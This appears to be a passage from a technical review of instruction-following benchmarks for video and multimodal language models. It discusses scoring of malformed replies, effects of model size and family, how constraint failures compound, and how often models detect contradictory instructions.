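Zhao and colleagues scored proprietary models differently from open ones. When a proprietary model's reply was malformed, or was missing because of a time-out or connection error, they excluded the question and computed the score from the remaining replies. Under that rule, InternVL3.5-2B would have scored 28% on video instead of 4.3%, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B would have scored 34% on text instead of 1.7%. The accuracy table therefore uses different denominators for open and proprietary models, which affects comparisons between them.

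Excluding malformed replies probably has little effect on the proprietary models' accuracy. At ten frames per second, GPT-4o gave a proper reply to 98.6% of the videos and had an accuracy of 28.4%. Counting the other 1.4% as wrong or leaving them out changes that accuracy by about 0.4 points. But Zhao and colleagues do not report how many replies they excluded, and it is unclear whether they did so before calculating the adherence rates. If they did, the proprietary models' near-perfect rates are partly a result of the exclusions, because some replies that broke the format were not counted. GPT-4o's rates are slightly below 100%, so the exclusions did not remove every formatting failure. "Malformed" may have meant something narrower, such as an empty or broken reply.

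Researchers who run multiple-choice tests without video also have to decide how to count unreadable replies, and they reasonably make different choices for different measures. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) examines whether models decline to answer when none of the options is right. It counts a completed reply with no readable letter as wrong when measuring ordinary accuracy, but uses only readable replies to calculate the rate of declining. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures how often a misleading hint leads a model to a wrong option. An unreadable reply neither resists nor adopts the hint, so the study leaves such replies out of one of its main measures and reports them separately.

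Excluding unusable replies can also hide a failure completely. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a statistical study of a hard exam for language models, a program could not extract an answer from 8.2% of the replies, mostly because the output was empty or the call to the model had failed. The study recorded these replies as missing data. One model, o1-mini, had no usable replies and so dropped out of the analysis. Counting them as wrong would have given it a score of zero and put it in last place.

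Whether invalid answers count as wrong can change a ranking, even among strong models. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of reading fate from the date and time of birth, the top three were Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max when invalid answers counted as wrong. Leaving those answers out moved Qwen3.8-Max from third to first. The study does not offer the second ranking as a replacement, because it depends on which calls happened to get through the gateway that connected the researchers to the models. A dropped connection is not evidence of whether a model can follow an instruction, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure to answer in the required form.

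Counting malformed replies as wrong is the better rule for someone who wants to put a model into a working program, since the program cannot use them. Someone who wants to know what a model sees in a video learns more from its accuracy on the replies that give an answer letter, provided there are enough of them and the adherence rate is reported too. Readers can calculate that accuracy if a benchmark publishes the adherence rate and the accuracy over all questions, as CNSL-bench does for its open models. It would also help to list failed connections separately.

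### Other tests that present the same content in several forms

CNSL-bench covers one subject and one very simple instruction, so a second comparison of this kind would be valuable. Several benchmarks present the same content in different forms, but they mostly don't test instruction-following. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same information as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and checked whether the answers agreed. They often did not, and the colour and resolution of the image affected performance even when the model had read the words in it correctly. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) posed 10,220 four-option questions, each in six combinations of text, vision and sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, did much worse when the content came as sound instead of text. Both studies measure which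 answer a model gives, not the form of its reply.

The closest match is *MCIF* (Papi, Züfle and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from recorded talks at a 2023 conference on language technology. Each talk is provided as a transcript, as sound and as video, and models must transcribe it, translate it, answer questions about it or summarise it. Requests come in English, German, Italian and Chinese, and the reply should be in the language of the request. Transcription, translation and most of the questions use 21 talks, or about two hours of video, while summaries use 100 talks. Papi and colleagues tested 22 open models of up to about 20 billion parameters, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where a model had a recommended system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, they added: "Only return the answer requested. Do not include any explanation or introductions."

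Papi and colleagues did not compute an adherence rate, although this would be a good setting for measuring adherence. They scored transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version. It can exceed 100% if a model writes a lot of unrelated text. They scored translations with COMET, an automatic estimate of translation quality. For summaries and answers they used BERTScore, which compares a text's meaning with that of a reference, on a scale where random text in the right language would score zero. A reply that does the wrong task scores badly on all of these measures, but so does a poor attempt at the right task.

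They found the failures to follow instructions by reading the outputs. The most striking concerns Ola, a model with 7 billion parameters that takes text, sound and video. Its word error rate was 14% when it transcribed whole talks, but 104% when the same talks were cut into segments of about 16 seconds. With the short segments, Ola often took the request to transcribe as a request to describe the slides. In one example, it copied labels and numbers from a chart instead of transcribing the speech. It translated the same segments reasonably well, with a COMET score of about 77, so it could evidently understand the speech, which the error rate alone would not show.

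When asked to summarise a talk, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B described a single slide. This was similar to its mistake on the sign videos, where it broke the letter-only instruction on about a third of them. Its average BERTScore for summaries was −7, below the level of random text. Other failures did not involve video. Tower+, which accepts only text, and GraniteSpeech, which accepts speech, sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. GraniteSpeech also answered a question about one talk by transcribing the talk through to the speaker's closing thanks.

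Papi and colleagues then tested the models that accept every kind of input on text, sound, silent video, and video with sound. Silent video generally gave the weakest results. On questions about short segments, only Qwen2.5-Omni did better from silent video than from sound, and by less than two points. Two of the three models that could process whole talks, Ola and MiniCPM-o-2, had BERTScores below zero when they summarised talks from silent video, which suggests that they replied in the wrong language or did the wrong task. But a silent recording of a talk shows only the slides and perhaps the speaker, while a transcript has every word spoken, so even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would write a worse summary from the silent recording. Failures to follow the answer format are much easier to identify in CNSL-bench, because the clip shows the whole sign and a model can reply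 with just a letter whether or not it understood the sign.

Papi and colleagues also drew the wording of each request from ten versions instead of using a fixed one. With this change, MiniCPM-o-2's word error rate on short segments rose from 145% to 207%. Like the sign-language results, MCIF's scores depend partly on the exact prompt. Papi and colleagues have released every model's outputs, so other researchers could count how many replies were in the right language and did the right task for each kind of input.

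## How much model size and model family explain

InternVL3.5-2B failed on the sign-language videos where two Qwen models of about the same size did not, so size alone cannot explain adherence. But that test is a poor way to measure the effect of size, because most models follow its one simple instruction nearly every time. Video-IFBench and IF-VidCap have much harder instructions and include several sizes of the same family.

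### Larger models in the same family

Liu and colleagues tested five model families in more than one size. The table gives the instruct models' overall TISR, the all-or-nothing score with the task gate. Gemma 4 is Google's open family, and Qwen2.5-Omni is an older Alibaba family that accepts sound as well as video.

| Family | 3B to 4B | 7B to 9B | 26B to 35B, with 3B or 4B active | 27B to 38B, dense | 235B to 397B, with 17B to 28B active |
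|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.6% | 13.5% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 16.4% | 19.6% | 18.6% | – | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 22.6% | 25.2% | 30.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | – | 16.0% | 18.5% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 19.5% | – | 29.7% | 35.4% | – |

The largest model in every family did best, but most of the gains are small for the number of parameters added. InternVL3.5 gained 6.7 points with about 28 times as many parameters, and Qwen3-VL gained 9.4 points with nearly 60 times as many. A single step up in size can make too little difference to measure. InternVL3.5-14B, which is not in the table, scored 16.6%, only 0.6 points above the 8B model, and each score has a margin of error of about two points.

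The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total or its active parameters, and neither number predicts the score by itself. The mixture-of-experts models with 3 or 4 billion active parameters scored 2.3 to 5.7 points below the dense model of roughly similar total size in their family. Yet Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beat the dense Qwen3.5-4B by more than five points while using fewer parameters per token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 25.3%, level with the dense 27B model. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 30B-A3B model did no better than the 8B model, although it needs nearly four times the memory. On VCIFBench, Xu and colleagues also found little difference between these two models, which passed 28.4% and 27.1% of instructions.

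IF-VidCap has a longer ladder of dense models, from an older family. Li and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Size | Instructions passed (ISR) | Format constraints (CSR) | Content constraints (CSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.5% | 66.5% | 34.5% |
| 7B | 10.9% | 73.8% | 39.7% |
| 32B | 15.2% | 77.0% | 48.9% |
| 72B | 17.5% | 83.2% | 48.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL's pass rate rose by two thirds from 3B to 7B parameters, but by less than a sixth from 32B to 72B. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 27.8% of the instructions. Ten undergraduates with no special training passed 31.9% after Li and colleagues merged their answers.

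Li and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes differ mainly in how they handle content, not format. Their InternVL3.5 results support this to some extent. With thinking mode off, moving from 8B to 38B raised the content score by 9.6 points and the format score by 7.2. Their Qwen2.5-VL results do not fit the claim, because from 3B to 72B the format score rose by 16.7 points and the content score by 14.2. The 72B model broke half as many format constraints as the 3B model, but it still failed more than half of the content constraints. Most of the improvement between 7B and 32B was in content, and all of it between 32B and 72B was in format, which suggests that the models differ in training as well as in size.

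### Differences between families

Gemma-4-31B scored 35.4% on Video-IFBench, five points more than the instruct version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about 13 times as many parameters. It also scored higher on each of the benchmark's four kinds of instruction. Qwen3.5-397B was also the judge for the main results, so any bias towards its own style of reply would have narrowed the gap. When Liu and colleagues scored the replies again with a smaller judge, Gemma still led, 38.8% to 33.1%. The lead applies only to direct answers, since the thinking variant of the 397B model scored 46.1%.

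Family matters much less among the small models than among the larger ones. Six recent instruct models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families, all scored between 16.0% and 19.6%, while the dense models of 27 to 38 billion parameters ranged from 20.8% to 35.4%. A newer generation did not help the small models much, since Qwen3.5-9B got the same 19.6% as Qwen3-VL-8B. The small models did differ on some types of instruction. Gemma-4-E4B passed 29.9% of the instructions with several tasks, against 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but it passed fewer of those that required choosing between branches (8.2% against 11.4%).

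The small models on IF-VidCap are a more mixed group, including older and specialised models, and their scores vary much more. Thirteen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters passed between 1.4% and 17.7% of the instructions, with optional thinking modes turned off. That range is wider than the range across all sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the largest of which is 24 times the size of the smallest. The best of the thirteen, Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-SFT, matched Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a tenth of the parameters. Age explains part of the spread, as Video-LLaVA, which passed 3.1%, dates from 2023.

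A larger model can do little to fix a weakness shared by a whole family, as in Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The 90B model passed 5.8% of the instructions, slightly fewer than Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It met 28.5% of the constraints that asked for JSON, compared with 25.5% for Llama's 11B model and 68.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Producing valid JSON doesn't require understanding the video, so poor vision is unlikely to explain the gap. A more plausible reason is that Llama's training included too few examples of JSON output, or too few that combined it with pictures, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

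### Models built to describe videos

Tarsier2-7B, a model trained specifically to write detailed captions, got the lowest score on IF-VidCap, even though every instruction there asks for some kind of caption. It scored 1.4%, or about 20 instructions out of 1,400.

Tarsier2 satisfied every constraint that asked for plain text, but only 0.2% of those that asked for JSON, 1.1% for a list and 2.9% for a table. A model that writes an ordinary paragraph whatever the user wants would produce this pattern, so the perfect score on plain text doesn't show that Tarsier2 followed those instructions. ARC-Hunyuan-Video-7B, which passed 2.3% of instructions, never produced the required JSON but met 94.4% of the plain-text constraints.

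Tarsier2 did not clearly describe videos better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, either. It scored 58.1% to Qwen's 59.4% on constraints about events and actions, and 54.2% to Qwen's 62.2% on constraints that asked for detail, Tarsier2's supposed strength. Li and colleagues attribute the lower detail score to the instructions, which ask for details of particular people, objects or actions instead of a description of everything.

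Tarsier2 also ran at a temperature of 0.7, while the Qwen2.5-VL models ran at 0.1. More random sampling might lose a model some points for broken brackets or miscounted words, but it could hardly explain why almost none of the requested lists were formatted as lists.

### InternVL3.5-8B on VCIFBench

The strangest result in the video benchmarks concerns a single small model. InternVL3.5-8B passed only 5.6% of the instructions in VCIFBench, or 17 out of 306. InternVL3.5-14B passed 24.8%, or 76. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, and the other benchmarks show nothing like it:

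| Benchmark and score | InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-14B | A Qwen model of similar size to the 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCIFBench, IPR | 5.6% | 24.8% | 27.1% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| Video-IFBench, TISR | 16.0% | 16.6% | 19.6% (Qwen3-VL-8B) |
| IF-VidCap, ISR, thinking off | 10.0% | not tested | 10.9% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |

When the 8B model failed an instruction on VCIFBench, it broke 2.9 constraints on average, and fewer than a quarter of its failures involved only one broken constraint. It satisfied 47.1% of the format constraints, compared with 78.7% for the 14B model. Xu and colleagues read the 8B model's replies and found mixed languages, answers to both branches of an instruction that called for one, and text that ran on without control.

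These faults could come from the model itself. Li and colleagues found that smaller models are more likely to lose control of their output when a video shows several objects or one continuous action. One reply they quote, about two pedestrians, repeats the word "Walk" until they cut it off. InternVL3.5-2B failed badly on sign videos, so at least one small model in the family has a serious problem that appears only with video. But the 8B model answered every sign video with a letter and satisfied 71.7% of the format constraints on IF-VidCap. If it were generally unable to control its replies to video, those scores would have been lower too.

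The way the researchers ran the model is the other possible cause. The three papers report these settings for it:

| | VCIFBench | IF-VidCap, thinking off | Video-IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 0.5 | 1 | recommended set-up |
| Resolution | up to 1080p | 448 by 448 pixels | recommended set-up |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.1 | recommended set-up |
| Repetition penalty | not reported | 1.05 | not reported |

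The low temperature is unlikely to be the cause, because it was the same on IF-VidCap. *InternVL3 5 8B*, a usage guide from vLLM, a popular program for running models, even sets the temperature to zero for ordinary use, but it recommends 0.6 for thinking mode to reduce repetition. If the 8B model ran in thinking mode on VCIFBench by mistake, a temperature of 0.1 could have caused some of the runaway text. The 1.05 in the table is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared slightly less likely to appear again. It might have stopped some loops, but it would not have kept the model from answering both branches.

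Resolution could matter more. On IF-VidCap, each frame was a single tile of 256 visual tokens. VCIFBench allowed much larger frames, which could take up to 3,328 tokens each if the software split them into 12 tiles. Ten such frames, or 20 seconds of video at that frame rate, would exceed the model's 32,000-token training window, but Xu and colleagues do not say how they divided the frames. The 14B model would have had the same overload, so this explanation works only if the larger model performs far better under it.

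A fault that affected only the 8B run would fit the results more easily. One candidate is an error in the chat template, the set of fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. With the wrong markers, a model may not end its reply where it should. In *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a post on a vLLM support forum, a user reported that InternVL3 read text in pictures much less accurately under vLLM than under another program. A reply traced earlier reports of the problem to an incorrect template in the model's published files, which the developers had since corrected. A forum reply about an older model is weak evidence, and nothing links this fault to VCIFBench, but it does show that a set-up error can make an InternVL model look much worse than it is.

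The hardware also differed. Xu and colleagues ran the 8B model on one graphics card and the 14B model on two, so the two runs cannot have had identical configurations. The 8B model's parameters take up about 17 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its card had 96 gigabytes, so the problem was not a lack of memory for the model itself.

The 8B model's 5.6% is more likely due to the set-up, or at least to a set-up that this model handles unusually badly. Its score did not collapse in three other tests on video, and it matched the 14B model in the only one that included both. Rerunning the 8B model with the Video-IFBench settings would largely settle the matter. It would also take little time, since all of Xu and colleagues' local runs together took about 32 hours. Until then, the 5.6% is poor evidence that an 8B model follows instructions worse than a 14B one. Without that score, VCIFBench provides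 little evidence about the effect of size or family, because the other six open models had pass rates between 24.5% and 29.4%, each with a margin of error of about five points.

### Unequal inputs

Comparisons between families are also less fair than they look when the models receive different numbers of frames from the same video. The clearest case is Video-IFBench, where GPT-5.4 received 50 frames per video regardless of length, while the Gemini models received one frame per second. The videos average about four minutes, so GPT-5.4 typically received roughly one frame every five seconds. In a ten-minute video, it received one every twelve seconds. At that rate, a model can easily miss the moment when someone opens a door, and so fail to follow an instruction like "mention only what happens before the door opens".

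GPT-5.4 passed 30.0% of the instructions on Video-IFBench, against 54.5% for Gemini-3-Pro. On VCIFBench, where Xu and colleagues sampled every video at the same rate for all models, GPT-5.4 scored 52.0% and Gemini-3-Pro 52.9%. The benchmarks differ in other ways, including longer videos and more complicated branches in Video-IFBench, so the missing frames may not explain the whole gap. Still, Gemma-4-31B's score of 35.4% on Video-IFBench doesn't show that it follows instructions better than GPT-5.4.

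The effect of sound is harder to assess. Liu and colleagues gave the original soundtrack to models that accept it and gave the others timestamped subtitles written by Gemini-3-Pro. Subtitles leave out a dog's bark or a change in someone's tone of voice, but they also make some tasks easier, since a model that must report when each person speaks can copy the times. Two models with the same total and active parameter counts allow a rough comparison. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which received the soundtrack, scored 18.0%, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which received subtitles, scored 18.6%. The two were trained differently, so this small gap could hide larger effects of sound.

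IF-VidCap also gave its models different amounts of video. For a clip of average length, about 20 seconds, Li and colleagues sampled roughly 40 frames for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20 for InternVL3.5-8B. Video-LLaVA got eight small frames regardless of clip length. Fewer, smaller frames could explain some of Video-LLaVA's errors about content, but not most of its format errors, because a model doesn't need to see the video to format text. For example, Video-LLaVA met only 10.4% of the constraints on Markdown, a simple way of marking up headings and bold text.

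The proprietary models in all three benchmarks are now out of date. The best ones on IF-VidCap, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, were already old when Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 to write their contradictory instructions. By December 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini 4, so the gap between small open models and the best available ones is probably wider than these tables show. The newest small models in the tables are from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the scores don't cover small models released since August 2026.

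## What happens when an instruction carries many constraints

The average instruction in VCIFBench carries about five constraints, and a model fails the instruction if it breaks any one of them. A model can therefore have a low instruction pass rate even if it does most of what users ask for. Qwen3-VL-8B satisfied 74.9% of the constraints but passed only 27.1% of the instructions. GPT-5.4 satisfied 87.2% of the constraints and passed 52.0% of the instructions.

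### How single errors add up

Xu and colleagues also measured how badly models failed. A near miss is a failed instruction with exactly one broken constraint.

| Model | Constraints satisfied | Instructions passed | Instructions passed if errors were independent | Near misses among failures | Broken constraints per failed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 52.0% | 50% | 74.8% | 1.35 |
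| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.6% | 52.9% | 49% | 75.7% | 1.44 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 75.1% | 26.8% | 24% | 52.7% | 1.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9% | 27.1% | 24% | 53.8% | 1.74 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 74.0% | 29.4% | 22% | 48.2% | 1.86 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 68.9% | 24.8% | 16% | 43.0% | 2.09 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.4% | 5.6% | 2% | 22.5% | 2.87 |

Xu and colleagues did not calculate the column for independent errors. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, and breaking one does not affect its chance of breaking another, it satisfies all k constraints with probability p^k. The average k can be estimated from the published figures. GPT-5.4 failed 147 instructions and broke an average of 1.347 constraints in each, or 198 in total. Those 198 are 12.8% of all constraints, so the benchmark has about 1,544, or five per instruction. With k = 5, GPT-5.4's per-constraint rate of 0.872 predicts that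 it satisfies every constraint in about 50% of instructions, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of 0.749 predicts about 24%. Both predictions are within four percentage points of the observed rates, so multiplication accounts for most of the gap between the per-constraint and whole-instruction scores.

The calculation is approximate and underestimates the pass rate for every model. One reason is that the number of constraints varies, and instructions with few constraints raise the average more than those with many lower it. If half the instructions had three constraints and half had seven, the prediction for Qwen3-VL-8B would rise from 24% to 28%. Most instructions have four to seven, so the real effect is probably smaller. Errors may also cluster in the same replies, leaving more replies with none. That could explain why InternVL3.5-14B's pass rate was nine points higher than predicted.

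Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models usually come close to satisfying every constraint, while weaker ones more often have cascading failures across several. Their reading of the replies supports the first claim, since GPT and Gemini typically gave a coherent answer that fitted the video but went over a word limit or left out one detail. The near-miss rates are weaker evidence of cascades. If there were five constraints and errors were independent, near misses would make up 75% of GPT-5.4's failures and 52% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, almost exactly as observed. A model that breaks more constraints will more often break two in one reply, even if neither error causes the other.

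Research on text-only models tests more directly whether constraints fail independently. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models instructions with 1 to 12 constraints that a program could check. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067 (0 means no relation, and 1 means they always fail together). With eight constraints, the models satisfied about 41% of individual constraints, and 5.7% of replies satisfied all eight. If each constraint independently had a 41% chance of being met, less than 0.1% of replies would satisfy all eight. But these averages combine very different models, and a few strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed at least half of the instructions until they reached seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three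 constraints or fewer.

Some models' errors clustered in the same replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of the constraints and passed 39.4% of the instructions, while Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% and passed only 12.4%. Vasileva's scoring may have contributed. Gemini put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, and when the tags were missing, the program checked the whole reply, including any reasoning, which could break many constraints at once.

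Multiplication also works only with pass rates measured while the other rules are present. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) combined up to ten rules for writing tasks and up to six for code. They multiplied the pass rates of the individual rules to predict how often models would follow all of them. For writing tasks, when the rates were measured alongside the other rules, the predictions were off by an average of four points with five rules and two points with ten. When each rule's rate was measured on its own, the errors were 21 and 34 points.

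The difference arises because some rules become much harder to follow in combination. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code below a maximum length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. VCIFBench measures its constraint pass rates on full instructions, so those rates already include any such effect. The fact that multiplying them fits the results well therefore does not show that constraints don't affect each other.

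### How pass rates fall as constraints accumulate

Across all ten models in VCIFBench, the instruction pass rate falls from 57.1% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight. Only 12 instructions have eight constraints, so 7.5% is about 9 passes in 120 replies. Applying the multiplication to each model separately and averaging the results gives 57% for two constraints and 14% for eight. The longest instructions may be harder than their number of constraints implies, but 12 instructions are too few to tell.

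The kind of constraint matters as well as the number. Gemini-3-Pro passed more instructions with five constraints than with four. Xu and colleagues explain that the four-constraint group has more difficult requirements about the video, while the five-constraint group has more about lists, plain text and tone.

Liu and colleagues measured the decline on Video-IFBench using only instructions with a single task. The scores are TISR, the all-or-nothing score with the task gate:

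| Model | 1–4 constraints | 5–8 constraints | 9 or more | Share of pass rate lost, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62.7% | 51.8% | 46.9% | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 59.3% | 47.5% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, thinking | 58.2% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.7% | 39.6% | 29.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 40.1% | 11.5% | 3.5% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38.4% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 82% |

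Gemini-3-Pro's pass rate fell by a quarter between the shortest and longest instructions, and Gemma-4-E4B's fell by more than four fifths. Weaker models decline faster because a model must satisfy every constraint to pass, so its success rates on the individual constraints multiply. A model that satisfies each constraint 95% of the time would pass 60% of instructions with ten constraints, while one that does so 75% of the time would pass 6%.

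However, Gemini-3-Pro's score falls less than multiplying the pass rates for individual constraints would predict. Liu and colleagues do not give the average number of constraints in each group, but if it was three in the first and ten in the last, a constant pass rate per constraint would have lowered the score from 62.7% to about 21%. The longest instructions may contain a larger share of easy constraints, or Gemini-3-Pro's errors may be concentrated in a minority of replies.

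Adding tasks to an instruction hurts performance much less than adding constraints. Gemini-3-Pro's task pass rate, which excludes constraints, stayed between 94.9% and 96.3% regardless of the number of tasks, and Gemma-4-E4B's stayed between 79.1% and 84.1%.

A text-only benchmark found no sign that models break constraints because they forget them. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than VCIFBench, placed one to three constraints in conversations of four to ten turns. With three constraints, most models' pass rates were about a third of what they were with one. Conversation length had no detectable effect, and the models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Text conversations differ from long videos, so these results do not rule out forgetting when the input is a video.

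### Constraints that are hard alone or in combination

Xu and colleagues compared how often models satisfied the same type of constraint in short and long instructions:

| Constraint | Up to 3 constraints | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the events | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Leave out specified content | 35.0% | 53.3% |
| Avoid repeating key words | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| Include specified content | 57.2% | 46.7% |
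| End with a sentence of a given pattern | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Reply in CSV, a plain-text table format | 80.0% | 61.4% |
| Use a given number of sentences | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Reply in a given language | 87.5% | 73.7% |

Xu and colleagues describe the constraints in the first four rows as hard in themselves and those in the last four as sensitive to the other constraints. Three of the hard ones have higher pass rates in long instructions. Extra constraints are unlikely to have helped, so the long instructions probably contained easier versions of these requirements. Differences in difficulty could also explain part of the drop in the last four rows. Xu and colleagues did not assign constraints at random, and some combinations occur in few instructions.

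A clearer test would vary the number of constraints while holding their difficulty steady, as Vasileva did for text. In that study, relative to its original level, the pass rate for constraints on a reply's structure fell about twice as much per added constraint as the rate for constraints on its wording. Pass rates fell fastest for constraints that a model has to track throughout the reply, which fits the drop in the sentence-count row.

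Xu and colleagues read replies and identified several ways in which one requirement can interfere with another. In the simplest case, a word limit conflicts with required detail, so the model either exceeds the limit to include everything the user wants from the video or leaves something out to stay within it. Style can also interfere with format, as when a model playing a character opens with a greeting instead of the exact phrase it was told to begin with. A model told to avoid a topic and write in another language sometimes avoids the forbidden word but still refers to the topic in a paraphrase.

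The task itself can have a similar effect. One instruction asked for a neutral description of how a face changed, without interpreting the emotion, but some models wrote that the man appeared happy. When asked for cooking instructions that included a comparison or simile, some models gave clear steps but left out the figure of speech.

These examples show how constraints can conflict, but not how often they do. If models regularly kept one constraint at the expense of another, failures on the two would be negatively correlated. Vasileva found a negative correlation for only one of 601 pairs. More often, failures were linked by a shared feature of the reply. For example, a wrong number of sentences broke every constraint that depended on that number. But the test had no video, so it could not include the conflict between reporting everything visible and staying within a word limit.

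### Format and content

Content constraints are harder than format constraints in all three video benchmarks. On VCIFBench, GPT-5.4 satisfied 92.5% of format constraints and 70.8% of content constraints, and Qwen3-VL-8B satisfied 81.4% and 57.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B did better on style (85.3%) than on structure (76.8%).

In Li and colleagues' IF-VidCap results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met all the format constraints in 52.5% of instructions, all the content constraints in 18.8%, and both in 10.9%. If the two were unrelated, it would meet both in 9.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 26.2%, compared with an actual 27.8%. Correct formatting is therefore a poor predictor of whether a reply's content meets the instruction. Perfect formatting alone would raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pass rate to about 19%, while perfect content alone would raise it to about 53%.

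Many of the hardest content constraints depend on time. On Video-IFBench, models did especially badly when they had to limit their answer to one stretch of the video, such as the part before a door opens, or report every moment when a person enters or leaves the frame. They also struggled to select people or objects by their role in an action, such as mentioning only the players who passed the ball.

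Format constraints still cause many failures. Li and colleagues found that length limits were a major difficulty, though larger models handled them better. Models also often made errors in complex JSON and in the number of items in a list. Among content constraints, models had more trouble leaving something out than including it.

### Instructions that contradict themselves

These scores all come from instructions that are meant to be possible to satisfy, but real users sometimes ask for incompatible things, especially after editing a request several times. VCIFBench includes a separate set of 100 contradictory instructions, called Conflict-100, to test whether models point out the contradiction without any hint that there is one. In one example, a reply about a cooking video must mention the visible ingredients, but its nouns may refer only to people or utensils. Seventy of the instructions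 contain two incompatible requirements, and 30 contain three that are incompatible only when all are present.

Ten models gave 1,000 replies to 100 instructions with conflicting requirements, and only 60 replies stated that the requirements could not all be met. Of these, 54 identified every requirement involved in the conflict. For 65 of the instructions, no model reported the conflict. Models reported it most often, at 10%, when an instruction required an exact copy of some text but also an incompatible alphabet or letter case, and least often, at 2%, when it required a particular item but prohibited the category the item belongs to.

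Xu and colleagues examined 152 replies that were well formed and consistent with the video, to exclude those that failed for other reasons. In 94.1% of them, the model attempted the task without recognising that the requirements conflicted. Models usually satisfied whichever requirements were convenient and broke the rest. Where a requirement to include something clashed with a prohibition and the reply clearly favoured one, the model followed the requirement in 23 of 25 cases.

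Xu and colleagues describe checks of the contradictions by GPT-5.6 but none by people, which is a possible weakness of the set. If GPT-5.6 missed a way to satisfy some of the instructions, a model would be right not to object to them. Such mistakes would have to be very common to explain a detection rate of 6%.

A model with a low detection rate may still be able to recognise contradictions. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text-only instructions. When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, GPT-4o scored 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When simply given an instruction with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the problem in 45% of cases. A prompt telling GPT-4o to look for conflicts and ask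 about them raised its rate of clarification requests from 1% to 96%, but it then also asked for clarification on 40% of the instructions that had no conflict.

Small models may fail to recognise a contradiction even when asked about it directly. Qwen2.5-3B scored 53.2% on these questions and Llama 3.2 3B scored 43.8%, while random guessing would score about 49%. Conflict-100 does not ask about the contradiction directly, so it cannot show whether a small video model missed it or recognised it and answered anyway.

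## Instructions that depend on the video, and changes of order or wording

Someone reviewing kitchen footage might write: "If the cook washes her hands before touching the chicken, list her steps in order. If she touches the chicken first, reply with the time. Otherwise, reply 'no chicken'." Each request is easy to carry out, but only one applies, and the model has to determine which from the video. Liu and colleagues call this a selection instruction. A nested instruction puts further conditions inside a branch. For example, if the cook washes her hands first and uses soap, the model should list her steps, but if she uses only water, it should write one sentence of advice. The model must judge the conditions at each level correctly to reach the request that applies.

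### How Video-IFBench builds the branches

When Liu and colleagues asked a model to write such instructions directly, the branches often came out too simple. They therefore built the structure first, starting from true facts about the video. A model rewrites each fact in three ways, as in this invented example:

| Version | Condition | True of the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact | The cook pours water into the pan | Yes |
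| Edited | The cook pours oil into the pan | No |
| Negated | The cook does not pour water into the pan | No |
| Edited and negated | The cook does not pour oil into the pan | Yes |

Without the last version, every condition containing "does not" would be false, and a model could rule out branches by their grammar alone.

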